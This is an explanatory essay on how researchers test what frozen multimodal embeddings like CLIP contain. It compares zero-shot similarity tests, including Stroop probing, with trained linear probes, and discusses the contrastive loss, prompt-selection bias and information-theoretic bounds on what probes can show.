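# Testing what multimodal models know: similarity scores without a trained classifier, compared with linear probes

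## Frozen embeddings and two ways to test them

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that handles more than one kind of input, most often images and text. Many of these models turn each input into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers that gives the input a position in a space. Inputs with similar content tend to be close together, so other software can search or classify images by their positions alone. Nobody assigns a meaning to each number by hand, so researchers have to find out by experiment what an embedding contains. For example, they might test whether a photograph's embedding indicates that the animal is a cat, or which of two cats is on the left.

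Researchers usually test what a multimodal model knows while it is frozen, meaning they leave its pre-trained weights unchanged. The similarity test compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of a few candidate descriptions and picks the closest, with no further training. The linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labeled embeddings and score on held-out examples. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same embeddings, and people disagree about what either result means.

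### How CLIP learns one space for images and text

The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder computes features from its input, multiplies them by a learned matrix to map them into a shared space, and scales the result to length one. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained both encoders from scratch on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet.

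Training runs in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, the model scores every image against every caption, which makes a table of about a billion scores, and only the diagonal of that table holds real pairs. The loss then sets two multiple-choice problems for each pair: find the right caption for this image among all the captions in the batch, and find the right image for this caption among all the images. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. For a batch of $N$ pairs the loss is

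$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much a small gap between scores matters. Training adjusts it along with the model's other parameters, from a starting value of 0.07. The loss is called "contrastive" because its denominators include the mismatched pairs, so a high score for a real pair doesn't lower the loss if the mismatched pairs score just as high.

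Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It runs from -1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). It is the natural score for CLIP because the embeddings enter the loss only through it. Training throws their lengths away and shapes the angles, so a score that depended on length would measure something training never made meaningful. (Euclidean distance between unit vectors is harmless, since its square is $2 - 2\cos$ and it gives the same ranking.)

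The formula has no term that compares two images or two captions, so training affects the angles between images, or between captions, only indirectly. The loss also would not change if every score in the table rose by 0.2. A cosine from CLIP therefore means little as an absolute number and has to be judged against the cosines of the alternatives.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the image encoder turns a photo into $z = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the text encoder turns "cat" into $(0.8, 0.6)$ and "dog" into $(0, 1)$. All three vectors already have length one, so the cosines are plain dot products:

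- cat: $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96$
- dog: $0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.80$

The predicted label is "cat". Dividing the scores by the temperature and normalising them gives "cat" a probability of about 91% at $\tau = 0.07$ and almost 100% at $\tau = 0.01$. The temperature changes this probability but not the predicted label. The embedding for "cat" points at 37 degrees, the photo's at 53 and the one for "dog" at 90, so the boundary halfway between the two labels is at about 63 degrees.

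Now suppose that the photo shows a dog, and that dog photos cluster around $(0.6, 0.8)$ while cat photos cluster around $(0.96, 0.28)$. Both clusters lie on the "cat" side of the boundary, so the similarity test labels every photo a cat and does no better than chance on a balanced set. But the clusters are well separated. A classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ for cat and $(0, 1)$ for dog gives the dog photo scores of 0.6 for cat and 0.8 for dog, and gives a typical cat photo 0.96 for cat and 0.28 for dog, so it labels both correctly. The two tests use the same image embeddings and differ only in their weights.

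### One formula, two sources of weights

Both methods choose the class $k$ with the largest score

$$w_k \cdot z$$

where $z$ is the image embedding and $w_k$ is a vector of weights for class $k$. In a similarity test, $w_k$ is the text encoder's embedding of the class name. In a linear probe, an optimiser fits $w_k$ to labelled examples, usually with a constant added for each class (which one can absorb into $w_k$ by appending a 1 to $z$).

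Radford and colleagues make the same point about their own classifier, describing it as a logistic regression with normalised inputs, normalised weights and no added constant. They call the text encoder a "hypernetwork", a network whose output is the weights of another. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) goes further and treats text prompts as linear probes, so its theorems cover both kinds of weights.

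The two tests differ in where their weights come from. Weights from the text encoder reflect how the captions used a word. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" is a breed of dog, but a text encoder given the bare word may well place it near athletes, which is why Radford's team wrote prompts such as "a photo of a {label}, a type of pet". A linear probe's weights are fitted to a labelled sample and can pick up whatever regularities it happens to contain. Researchers use selectivity to measure how far a probe's accuracy exceeds what it could achieve with randomly assigned labels.

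The choice can matter even when the image embeddings seem good. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compares CLIP-style models whose text encoders differ in size. Past some size, a larger text encoder lowered accuracy in similarity tests, while linear-probe accuracy, averaged over 31 datasets, levelled off or kept rising.

For CLIP's vision-transformer models, Radford's team fitted their probes to the image features just before the projection into the shared space. That projection is a matrix multiplication, and rescaling the projected image vector to length one does not change which class scores highest. So for any similarity test, some set of probe weights on the earlier features gives exactly the same answers. Some probes have no equivalent similarity test, because a probe can also use directions that the projection discards. When a probe beats a similarity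 test, some of the gap may therefore come from the extra information in the earlier features.

It is also possible to mix the two sources. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, assume that the images of a class scatter around an unknown centre with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the embedding of the class name is a noisy guess at the same centre with variance $\delta^2$. Given $n$ labelled images with average $\bar{x}$ and a class name with embedding $t$, the best estimate of the centre is

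$$\frac{n\bar{x} + \kappa t}{n + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

A class name then counts exactly as much as $\kappa$ labelled images. With $n = 0$ this is the similarity test, and with large $n$ the name hardly matters. In the example above, with $\kappa = 4$ and labelled photos at the centre of each cluster, the dog photo is still classified as a cat after one or two labelled photos per class, but as a dog after three.

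Bensaid and colleagues measured $\kappa$ at 4 for CLIP and at 4 to 8 across the contrastive models they tried. It was only about 1 for an image encoder trained without text and then given a lightweight text component. These figures are rough estimates because the model behind $\kappa$ assumes the same spread in every direction, which real embeddings surely violate. The model is still good for separating two reasons a similarity test can fail: the images of a class may be scattered, or the embedding of its name may be in the wrong place.

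### What "zero-shot", "non-parametric" and "knowledge" mean

In computer vision, "zero-shot" traditionally meant recognising categories that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues use it more broadly, for datasets the model was not trained on. They gathered CLIP's training pairs using 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, so the data certainly included common categories such as cats. *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* (2024) uses the older meaning and tests only on classes held out from the training of the alignment, so that concepts cannot leak in through web captions. For a similarity test on CLIP, "zero-shot" means only that no labelled examples of the task were used to build the classifier.

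Zero-shot scores can still depend on researchers' choices. *Is BERT Blind?* (Alper, Fiman and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) calls its similarity scores "strictly zero-shot", but for each model it reports the best result over a range of prompt wordings. The paper presents that maximum as a rough bound on what one can extract from the model, which is reasonable, but finding the best wording requires the correct answers.

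"Non-parametric" here means that the test fits no weights to the task. The term can mislead because it is also used for methods that need labels. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) replaced a classifier's learned class weights with stored embeddings of individual images, so that $w_k \cdot z$ became a dot product between two embeddings. They classified each new image by a vote among its 200 nearest neighbours, weighted by cosine similarity. This procedure fits no weights, but every neighbour needs a label. The "non-parametric" probe that Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) use in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* also needs labelled examples, because it measures whether a vector is closer in angle to the average positive example or to the average negative one.

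Some papers call a similarity test a probe. *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023), for example, uses the term "zero-shot linear probe" for a direction built from the embeddings of twenty hand-picked adjectives. By the definitions above, this is a similarity test because its weights come from the text encoder.

"Knowledge" is the loosest of the three terms. Alper and Averbuch-Elor use "inherent knowledge" to mean what a model acquired in pre-training rather than in further training. *COPEN* (2022), a benchmark of conceptual knowledge in language models, treats a zero-shot score as a lower bound on such knowledge, because the model may hold more than the prompt brings out. It also accepts linear probes as evidence, because a shallow classifier has too little capacity to solve the task alone. Philosophical accounts of knowledge generally require that a true representation also be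 justified, or that it arise from the agent's intellectual virtues, as Baker, Lange and colleagues note in *Use and usability* (2026). Neither test checks for these conditions, so "knowledge" in this literature is best read as shorthand for information that a model gained in pre-training and that some procedure can recover.

### Present, aligned, used

That shorthand still covers three separate questions, and much of the disagreement about the two tests comes from running them together.

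**Is the information present in the embedding?** In the weakest sense, information about a property is present if the vector depends statistically on that property. This is a very low bar. Baker and colleagues point out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Researchers therefore tend to ask whether the information is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe can recover it on held-out examples. The retina's output, for example, carries the identity of the object in view, but it needs much more processing before a linear classifier could read that identity. A failed linear probe may mean only that the information is in some other format. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cites considerable evidence that nonlinear probes can find information that linear ones miss, though a powerful enough probe may be computing the property itself instead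 of reading it from the embedding.

**Is the information aligned with words?** Cross-modal alignment is how well the image and text embeddings of the same content match in the shared space. In the example, the embeddings of the dog photos differ clearly from those of cats but match poorly with the embedding of the word "dog".

Work on real models suggests one way in which this could happen. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, a separation known as the modality gap. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, broke the embeddings of six CLIP-style models into sums of learned directions. Some directions were active only for images, some only for text, and some for both. When the researchers removed the single-modality directions, the gap nearly closed, and the models still matched images with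 captions about as well as before, with the largest loss in the smaller of the two original CLIP models. The shared directions, then, carry nearly all of the alignment. Poor cropping is an example of what the image-only directions record. A linear probe could put weight on such a direction, whereas a text embedding has next to nothing there, so a similarity test would miss the information. (The researchers worked with approximate reconstructions of the embeddings, so the division in the originals may be less clean.)

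*Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion that, to perform its task, the system must use the information that a pattern of activations bears about a property. This is a causal claim, and it makes sense only for a specified system and task. For CLIP alone, the output is the similarity score, so a similarity test observes the model's own output but doesn't show which image features produced it. In a generative vision-language model such as LLaVA, a language model receives image embeddings and answers in text. A probe may recover the number of cats from the image embedding while the language model's answer depends on something else. To find out, researchers need to change the internal vector and check whether the answer changes.

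## The case for testing without training a classifier

The main argument for similarity tests is that they adjust no weights to the task, so whatever they find must come from pre-training. *COPEN* gives this as the reason research on language models' knowledge relies so heavily on zero-shot tests. A trained classifier, by contrast, may have learned part of the task from its labelled examples.

A model that fails the test may have learned the fact in one wording and be unable to produce it in another. This point goes back to *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which tested BERT, a language model trained on text alone to fill in hidden words. Given "DirectX is developed by ____", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft second. Given "____ released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first. Testing only the first wording would have suggested that BERT lacked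 the fact. This is why *COPEN* treats zero-shot scores as a lower bound on knowledge and fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights on the task, as an upper bound.

The lower bound can be very loose. In one *COPEN* task, a model is given an entity, such as a football club, and has to pick which of 21 candidates is the same kind of thing. BERT scored 20% zero-shot, 16% with a linear probe and 27% with fine-tuning, compared with 5% for guessing. In another task, the model judges whether statements such as "Mammals raise their young on milk" are true. BERT's zero-shot score on that task was 49%, no better than chance, but a linear probe reached 62%. So neither zero-shot testing nor linear probing reliably gets more out of the same model.

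Testing without training also has practical advantages. Researchers need labels only to score the answers, and they have no training settings to choose. They can therefore run the same test on many models without the risk that the settings happen to suit one of them. They can also use very small test sets. One of the colour tests below has only 15 items and nine possible answers, while a linear probe for it would have several thousand weights to fit.

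### Stroop probing

Alper and colleagues wanted to find out whether training on images leaves visual knowledge in a text encoder, for instance that bananas are yellow. With BERT this is easy to test. One gives it "A photo of a ____ banana" and compares the probabilities it assigns to the colour words. CLIP's text encoder has no output layer for predicting hidden words, since its training never required one. It can only turn a whole text into an embedding. The researchers invented a method they call Stroop probing to get around this:

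1. Embed the sentence with a blank in it. (CLIP has no special token for a blank, so a fixed placeholder goes there.)
2. Embed the sentence again with each candidate word in the blank.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each completed sentence and the sentence with the blank.
4. Pick the candidate with the highest cosine.

If $M$ is the text encoder, $t_m$ the sentence with the blank and $t_c$ the sentence completed with word $c$, the score and the answer are

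$$s_c = \frac{M(t_m)\cdot M(t_c)}{\|M(t_m)\|\,\|M(t_c)\|}, \qquad c^* = \arg\max_c s_c$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the encoder maps "A photo of a ____ banana" to the vector $(3, 4)$, the version with "yellow" to $(5, 12)$ and the version with "blue" to $(12, 5)$. These vectors have lengths 5, 13 and 13.

- yellow: $(3 \times 5 + 4 \times 12)/(5 \times 13) = 63/65 \approx 0.97$
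- blue: $(3 \times 12 + 4 \times 5)/(5 \times 13) = 56/65 \approx 0.86$

The answer is "yellow", because it changed the direction of the sentence's embedding less.

The name comes from the Stroop effect in psychology, in which people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. By analogy, a word that clashes with its context should change the sentence's embedding more than a word that fits.

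CLIP's loss never compares two captions directly, so it isn't obvious that this should work. A plausible explanation is that "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a yellow banana" describe much the same photographs. Training would then pull both captions towards the same image embeddings, and so towards each other.

### What "Is BERT Blind?" found

Alper and colleagues compared frozen text encoders trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa, ERNIE and several related models) with ones trained on images and text (CLIP, FLAVA and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP). The tests used no images.

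Three tasks tested visual properties. The concreteness task used 14,562 nouns that people had rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The researchers correlated these ratings with cosine similarities from prompts such as "I see the ____". The colour task had nine possible answers and used two lists, one of 52 everyday words and one of 15 fruits and vegetables. For the shape task, the researchers built a list of 109 things that people consistently associate with a circle, a triangle or a rectangle.

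They added non-visual language tasks to check that CLIP wasn't simply better at everything. These included filling in a missing place name in a question or a missing verb in a sentence from a children's book, and deciding whether a sentence came from a positive or a negative film review. The table gives each model's score with its best prompt.

| Task | Best text-only model | CLIP | OpenCLIP | FLAVA |
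|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concreteness (correlation) | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Colour, 52 words | 49% | 84% | 94% | 88% |
| Colour, 15 fruits and vegetables | 47% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shape | 59% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
| Missing place name (216 options) | 23% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Missing verb (10 options) | 91% | 13% | 21% | 12% |
| Sentiment (2 options) | 70% | 56% | 56% | 52% |

The models trained with images are well ahead on every visual task and far behind on the non-visual tasks. Size doesn't explain their lead on the visual tasks, since CLIP's text encoder has 63 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million. Some of CLIP's colour errors are reasonable answers, such as black for ash, where the answer key has grey, and red for an apple, where the key has green.

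One weakness of this comparison is that, outside the concreteness task, it used the hidden-word test for most of the text-only models but the Stroop test for CLIP. In their supplement, Alper and colleagues also report BERT's results on the Stroop test. Its score on missing verbs fell from 90% to 5%, below the 10% expected from guessing, and its score on the 52 colour words fell from 35% to 14%. It was fair to give BERT the test that suits it, but since BERT can fill in nine verbs out of ten and still fail the Stroop version, we can conclude very little from CLIP's failure on the same sentences about how much English CLIP has learned.

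The supplement also has two linear-probe experiments, on different tasks, scored by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the visual task, a probe predicts from a sentence whether a second person would be visible in the scene. Riley would be visible in "Alex cutting Riley's hair" but not in "Alex counting Riley's vote". CLIP scored 0.82 and the text-only models scored 0.77 to 0.80. In the non-visual task, a probe predicts whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. CLIP scored 0.70 and the text-only models scored 0.75 to 0.79.

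Both results have the same direction as the zero-shot ones, but the gaps are much smaller. The researchers' explanation for the visual task is that training let every model learn it to some extent. Alternatively, the zero-shot tests may have understated what the weaker group knew in both cases. These figures can't show which explanation is right, because the tasks differ from the zero-shot ones. The visual test set also has only 200 sentences, so I would not read much into a lead of 0.02 over RoBERTa.

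### The same question with a trained classifier

A year earlier, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) had used a classifier to study a similar question in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*. They collected the typical colours, shapes and materials of objects from Visual Genome, a set of images with labelled contents. They put each object's name into a template sentence, embedded the sentence with a frozen text encoder, and trained a logistic regression to predict the property from the embedding.

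CLIP scored 64% on colour, 80% on shape and 63% on material. BERT scored 51%, 78% and 51%. Oscar, a BERT-like model trained on images and text, scored about the same as CLIP. The models trained with images are ahead again, but CLIP's lead over BERT is 12 points on colour and under two on shape. In the zero-shot comparison, its lead over the best text-only model was 35 points on the 52 colour words and 21 on shape. The datasets differ (Zhang's team used twelve colours and twelve shapes), so I would treat this only as a hint that training a classifier narrows the gap.

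Zhang and colleagues tested BERT in several other ways on the same properties, which gives a cleaner comparison.

| How they tested BERT | Where labels came in | Colour | Shape | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word, averaged over templates | Nowhere | 12% | 7% | 30% |
| Hidden word, correct if any template is right | Every test item | 42% | 64% | 55% |
| Hidden word, prompt tuned by gradient descent | Training set | 47% | 76% | 45% |
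| Logistic regression | Training set and choice of template | 51% | 78% | 51% |

BERT's knowledge of shapes is somewhere between nothing and 78%, depending on the test. The 7% is a valid lower bound and close to useless. The higher figures are harder to interpret. A tuned prompt or a classifier can learn which shapes are common, and the any-template rule rewards guessing. With seven templates and twelve shapes, a program that guessed at random for each template would be right at least once for 46% of objects. (BERT's guesses under different templates surely overlap, so its own baseline is lower.)

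To find out which part of pre-training the knowledge came from, Zhang's team also trained a BERT model from scratch on Oscar's image captions, without the images. Under the any-template rule, this model scored 70% on colour and 91% on shape, better than Oscar's 60% and 89%. On material it scored 55%, the same as ordinary BERT and well below Oscar's 75%.

Alper and colleagues tested a cruder version of this idea. They counted which colour word most often comes directly before each noun in 2.3 billion captions from the data behind OpenCLIP. The counts gave the right colour for 55% of the words in the larger colour set and 71% in the smaller one. OpenCLIP did better, with 94% and 80%, but the counts alone beat every text-only model. When a similarity test shows that CLIP associates bananas with yellow, that knowledge comes from pre-training, but quite a lot of such knowledge could have come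 from the captions.

### Labels that enter through the prompt

The argument at the start of this section assumes that nothing about the test depends on the answers. "Is BERT Blind?" doesn't quite meet that condition, because it uses the labels to choose which prompt's score to report. It used ten prompts for colour, including "A picture of a ____ banana" and "What is the color of a banana? ____".

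Giving each model its best prompt raises the scores considerably. On the 52 colour words, CLIP's accuracy is 84% with its best prompt but 67% averaged over the prompts, and FLAVA's falls from 88% to 52%. CLIP's lead over the best text-only model changes much less. On colour it is 35 points with the best prompts and 37 with averages, and on shape it goes from 21 points to 18. So I think the paper's main conclusion is safe but its absolute scores are inflated.

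Why does taking a maximum matter for the lower bound? Let $A_p$ be the accuracy that prompt $p$ would have on an unlimited supply of test items, and $\hat{A}_p$ its measured accuracy on the $n$ items available. If researchers fix the prompt in advance, the measured score is right on average and the lower-bound argument goes through. If they take the best of $K$ prompts, the winner will tend to be a prompt that is both good and lucky. For independent test items, standard results give

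$$\max_p A_p \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_p \hat{A}_p\right] \;\le\; \max_p A_p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2n}}$$

According to the lower-bound argument, the model's knowledge is at least $\max_p A_p$. But the expected best score is also at least $\max_p A_p$ and could be larger or smaller than the model's knowledge, so the reported maximum can overstate what the model knows. Alper and colleagues describe their best scores as a rough *upper* bound on each model's ability.

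The square root limits how much luck can add. With ten prompts, that limit is 28 percentage points for 15 test items, 15 points for 52 items, and half a point for 50,000. Luck could therefore have added a lot to CLIP's 80% on the 15 fruits and vegetables, but CLIP's 35-point lead on the 52 words is too large to come from luck alone.

Choosing the prompt on separate examples removes the luck. Jiang and colleagues did this for facts such as people's birthplaces and religions. BERT scored 31% with hand-written prompts and 34% with the best single prompt for each type of fact. It reached 40% with a weighted combination of prompts, whose weights were fitted to the separate examples. Counting a fact as known whenever any prompt in the collection produced it gave a score of 53%.

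*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a similar rule to Zhang's any-template rule. It counts a fact as within a model's knowledge if at least one phrasing draws out the right answer, but it also requires the model to give that answer a probability above one half, which makes lucky guesses much less likely. Zhang's rule has no such threshold, and neither does picking the option with the highest cosine similarity.

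Testing on separate examples doesn't remove every problem, because the training examples still reveal which answers are common. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, fitted a simple word-counting classifier to the kind of training facts that researchers use for tuning prompts. Without any language model, it predicted 25% of the test facts, which were about different people and things. For example, it learned that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. They also tuned prompts for a network with BERT's architecture and random weights, and even this network got some facts right.

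Zhong and colleagues then divided the test facts into easy ones, which models fitted only to the training facts could predict, and hard ones. An earlier automatic search for prompts had raised BERT's overall score from 31% to 42%, with a gain of 27 points on the easy facts and 2 on the hard ones. Their own method, which tunes the prompt as a set of free vectors, gained 34 points on the easy facts and 9 on the hard ones. So tuning does uncover some real knowledge, but most of the improvement was on facts that could be predicted from the training facts alone.

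Choosing among ten hand-written prompts is far milder than this. The choice can pass at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information from the labels to the test. The trouble grows with the number of choices, as experiments on ordinary image classification show. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested SigLIP 2, a more recent relative of CLIP, on ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

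| Prompt for SigLIP 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Worst single template ("a origami {class name}") | 79.9% |
| Best single template ("itap of a {class name}", short for "I took a picture") | 84.5% |
| Average of seven templates | 85.0% |
| Best of eight templates for each class, using the labels | 90.0% |
| Best of eight templates for each image, using the labels | 92.0% |

Choosing one template for the whole dataset changes accuracy by a few points. Choosing one for each class adds five more points, but some of that gain clearly doesn't reflect what the model knows. For the class "polecat", the origami template reached 84% accuracy, while the next best reached only 52%. ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats, and only 32% of its polecat images are labeled correctly, so the origami template seems to have scored highest by matching the labeling errors.

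### Fixed and averaged prompts

Fixing the prompt in advance is the obvious remedy, but the fixed prompt can be a bad one. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) reports a CLIP-style model that scored 3% on one dataset with the official template and 42% with a plain "photo" template. The 3% score is still a valid lower bound, but it would be badly misleading in a comparison with a model that happened to work well with the official template.

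Averaging the embeddings of several templates is better than relying on one. In the ImageNet results above, the average of seven beat each template used alone and needed no labels. To measure sensitivity to the choice of prompt, researchers can report the whole spread of scores. *A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer* (2025) uses 100 prompts for each diagnosis, draws from them at random many times, and reports the mean score with a 95% interval.

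Such reporting is not yet the norm. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) examined six text-embedding models that take a written instruction along with the text. They ran each model on 11 tasks with about 40 reasonable instructions per task, and compared the results with the scores on a public leaderboard. Most models' published scores were above the median for their instructions, though some were far below it. Someone who chose the instructions for all six models could put any of them in first place, including the one that normally comes last. A developer who could choose only its own model's instructions could still move one model from fifth place to third. The researchers call this "prompt hacking" and note that it can happen without bad intent, when a developer reports the prompt that worked best during development.

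There is some disagreement about how serious prompt sensitivity is. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that in generative language models much of it comes from the scoring method. They tested Gemma 2 on a set of science exam questions with twelve prompt templates. When they scored it by comparing the likelihoods of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model answered freely and a second language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. CLIP can't generate answers, so similarity tests can't use this method. The result does support one claim made by those who treat similarity scores as a lower bound on what a model knows, namely that a low score under an awkward prompt is often no evidence of ignorance.

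*DEFTS* (2026) found something similar in CLIP itself. Better templates steadily raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. The researchers also projected images into the subspace spanned by the class names' embeddings and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. The accuracy of this second method hardly depended on the template. The wording mostly changed the positions of the class names' embeddings and had little effect on how well the subspace separated the images. But this check needs labelled images to compute the class averages, so it loses the main advantage of a similarity test.

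Choosing the best prompt for a similarity test takes labelled data, which matters when comparing the test with a trained probe. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) addressed the same issue for language models that learn from a handful of examples in the prompt. Prompts chosen with a large labelled set beat prompts chosen with only the five permitted examples by 5 to 7 points, and the paper concluded that earlier work had overestimated these models. It proposed comparing a method that tunes its prompt on labelled data with methods trained on the same total amount of data. By that standard, CLIP's best colour prompt should be compared with a linear probe trained on the same few dozen labelled words. I expect such a probe to do badly, so the similarity test probably keeps its advantage where labels are scarce, even after counting the labels used to choose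 the prompt.

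## The case for trained linear probes

Where labels are plentiful, a linear probe can find information that no prompt brings out. The usual recipe has five steps:

1. Run the frozen model on every labelled example and save the embeddings.
2. Split the examples into a training set and a test set.
3. Rescale each number in the embedding to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training set, and apply the same scaling to the test set.
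4. Fit a logistic regression on the training set, with a penalty on large weights.
5. Report its accuracy on the test set, next to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

Logistic regression turns the class scores $w_k \cdot z$ into probabilities,

$$q(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot z + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot z + b_j}}$$

and looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(y_i \mid z_i) + \lambda \sum_k \|w_k\|^2$$

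The left-hand term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The right-hand term is the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

The penalty and the test set matter because a linear probe can fit arbitrary labels when the dataset is small. With embeddings of 768 numbers, it can perfectly fit any yes/no labelling of 769 images, even a random one, unless the embeddings all lie on one hyperplane. Perfect training accuracy on a dataset this small is therefore not evidence that the embeddings encode the property being tested.

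The other steps can also produce misleading results. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) report in *Cosine Misleads* that without rescaling, their probes' accuracy depended more on the size of the activations than on the information in them. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) keeps all of a speaker's recordings in either the training set or the test set, because a probe could otherwise score well by recognising voices. Researchers can also try every layer of a model and report the best one, which is a version of the best-prompt problem. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by using only the training data to choose the layer.

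### Information that no caption names

A probe needs only labels, whereas a similarity test needs a text embedding for every possible answer, so it works only for things that captions describe. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that the embeddings of CLIP and similar image encoders carry traces of an image's JPEG compression and of the camera that took it. Captions rarely mention JPEG quality, so there is no reason to expect the text embedding of "a photo saved at JPEG quality 50" to be closer to such photos than to others. The traces matter in practice because they affect which images a search returns as similar. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) looks for more attributes of this kind, such as sharpening, exposure time and focal length, and counts one as linearly separable when accuracy is well above chance.

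A probe can also succeed when captions name the property but the two encoders represent it differently, as with the dog photos in the two-dimensional example. Probes that detect which colour belongs to which object seem to be a real case of this.

Finally, probes work on any vector inside any model, including vectors that have no counterpart in text. Some vision-language models produce a few extra internal vectors after processing an image and before answering a question about it. Developers train these vectors to resemble the embedding of the relevant part of the image, and often judge the result by cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of such a model, based on Qwen2.5-VL, and compared them on a visual search benchmark. Versions with higher cosine similarity tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of -0.94 between the two. In one version, cosine similarity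 rose from 0.56 to 0.78 while accuracy fell from 70% to 57%.

Linear probes helped to explain this. The researchers fitted one probe to the extra vectors and another to the later internal state from which the model produces its answer. The later probe's accuracy had a correlation of +0.98 with benchmark accuracy. This is limited evidence, because there were only five versions and a probe placed where the model is about to answer ought to track its answers. The probe on the extra vectors is more informative. It predicted the correct option 33% to 42% of the time, compared with 37% for always choosing "A". The vectors could therefore closely resemble their targets and still contain very little linearly decodable information about the answer.

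### A lower bound on information

Accuracy isn't the only thing a probe measures. Its cross-entropy also gives a lower bound on how much information the embedding holds about the label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, set out the argument. Let $H(Y)$ be the entropy of the label, meaning how uncertain it is before anyone sees the embedding, and let $H(Y \mid Z)$ be the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference:

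$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

Nobody can compute $H(Y \mid Z)$ directly, because that would take the true probability of each label given each embedding. But the probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples is

$$\mathrm{CE}(q) = H(Y \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid Z))\big]$$

The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. So the cross-entropy is at least $H(Y \mid Z)$, and

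$$I(Z;Y) \ge H(Y) - \mathrm{CE}(q)$$

A yes/no label that is "yes" half the time carries 1 bit of information. If a probe's held-out cross-entropy is 0.3 bits, the embedding holds at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits about the label. A probe would reach 0.3 bits by giving the correct answer a probability of 81% every time. A bad probe makes the bound looser but not false, provided the cross-entropy is measured on enough examples that the probe was not fitted to.

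With real data the bound can be weak. Zhang and colleagues had 191 questions with four options each, and the correct options had an entropy of 1.83 bits. For one version of their model, the probe on the answering state had an accuracy of 66% but a cross-entropy of 1.89 bits, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. This is probably because the probe was sometimes confidently wrong. A question where it gives the correct option a probability of 1% contributes a loss of 6.6 bits. Fano's inequality, which uses only the accuracy, gives a bound of about 0.36 bits for the same probe. Both bounds are therefore worth checking, though neither figure is precise with 191 questions.

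There is also a limit in the other direction. The model computes the embedding $Z$ from the input $X$ alone, so the embedding can't hold more information about the label than the input did:

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

Pimentel and colleagues show that BERT's embeddings hold exactly as much information as the original sentence, as long as no two sentences get the same embeddings. The same reasoning applies to any set of images that all get different embeddings, even from an encoder with random weights. The information that a photo shows a cat, for example, is already in the pixels before CLIP processes them. We can therefore infer little about what a model learned from the presence of information in its embeddings.

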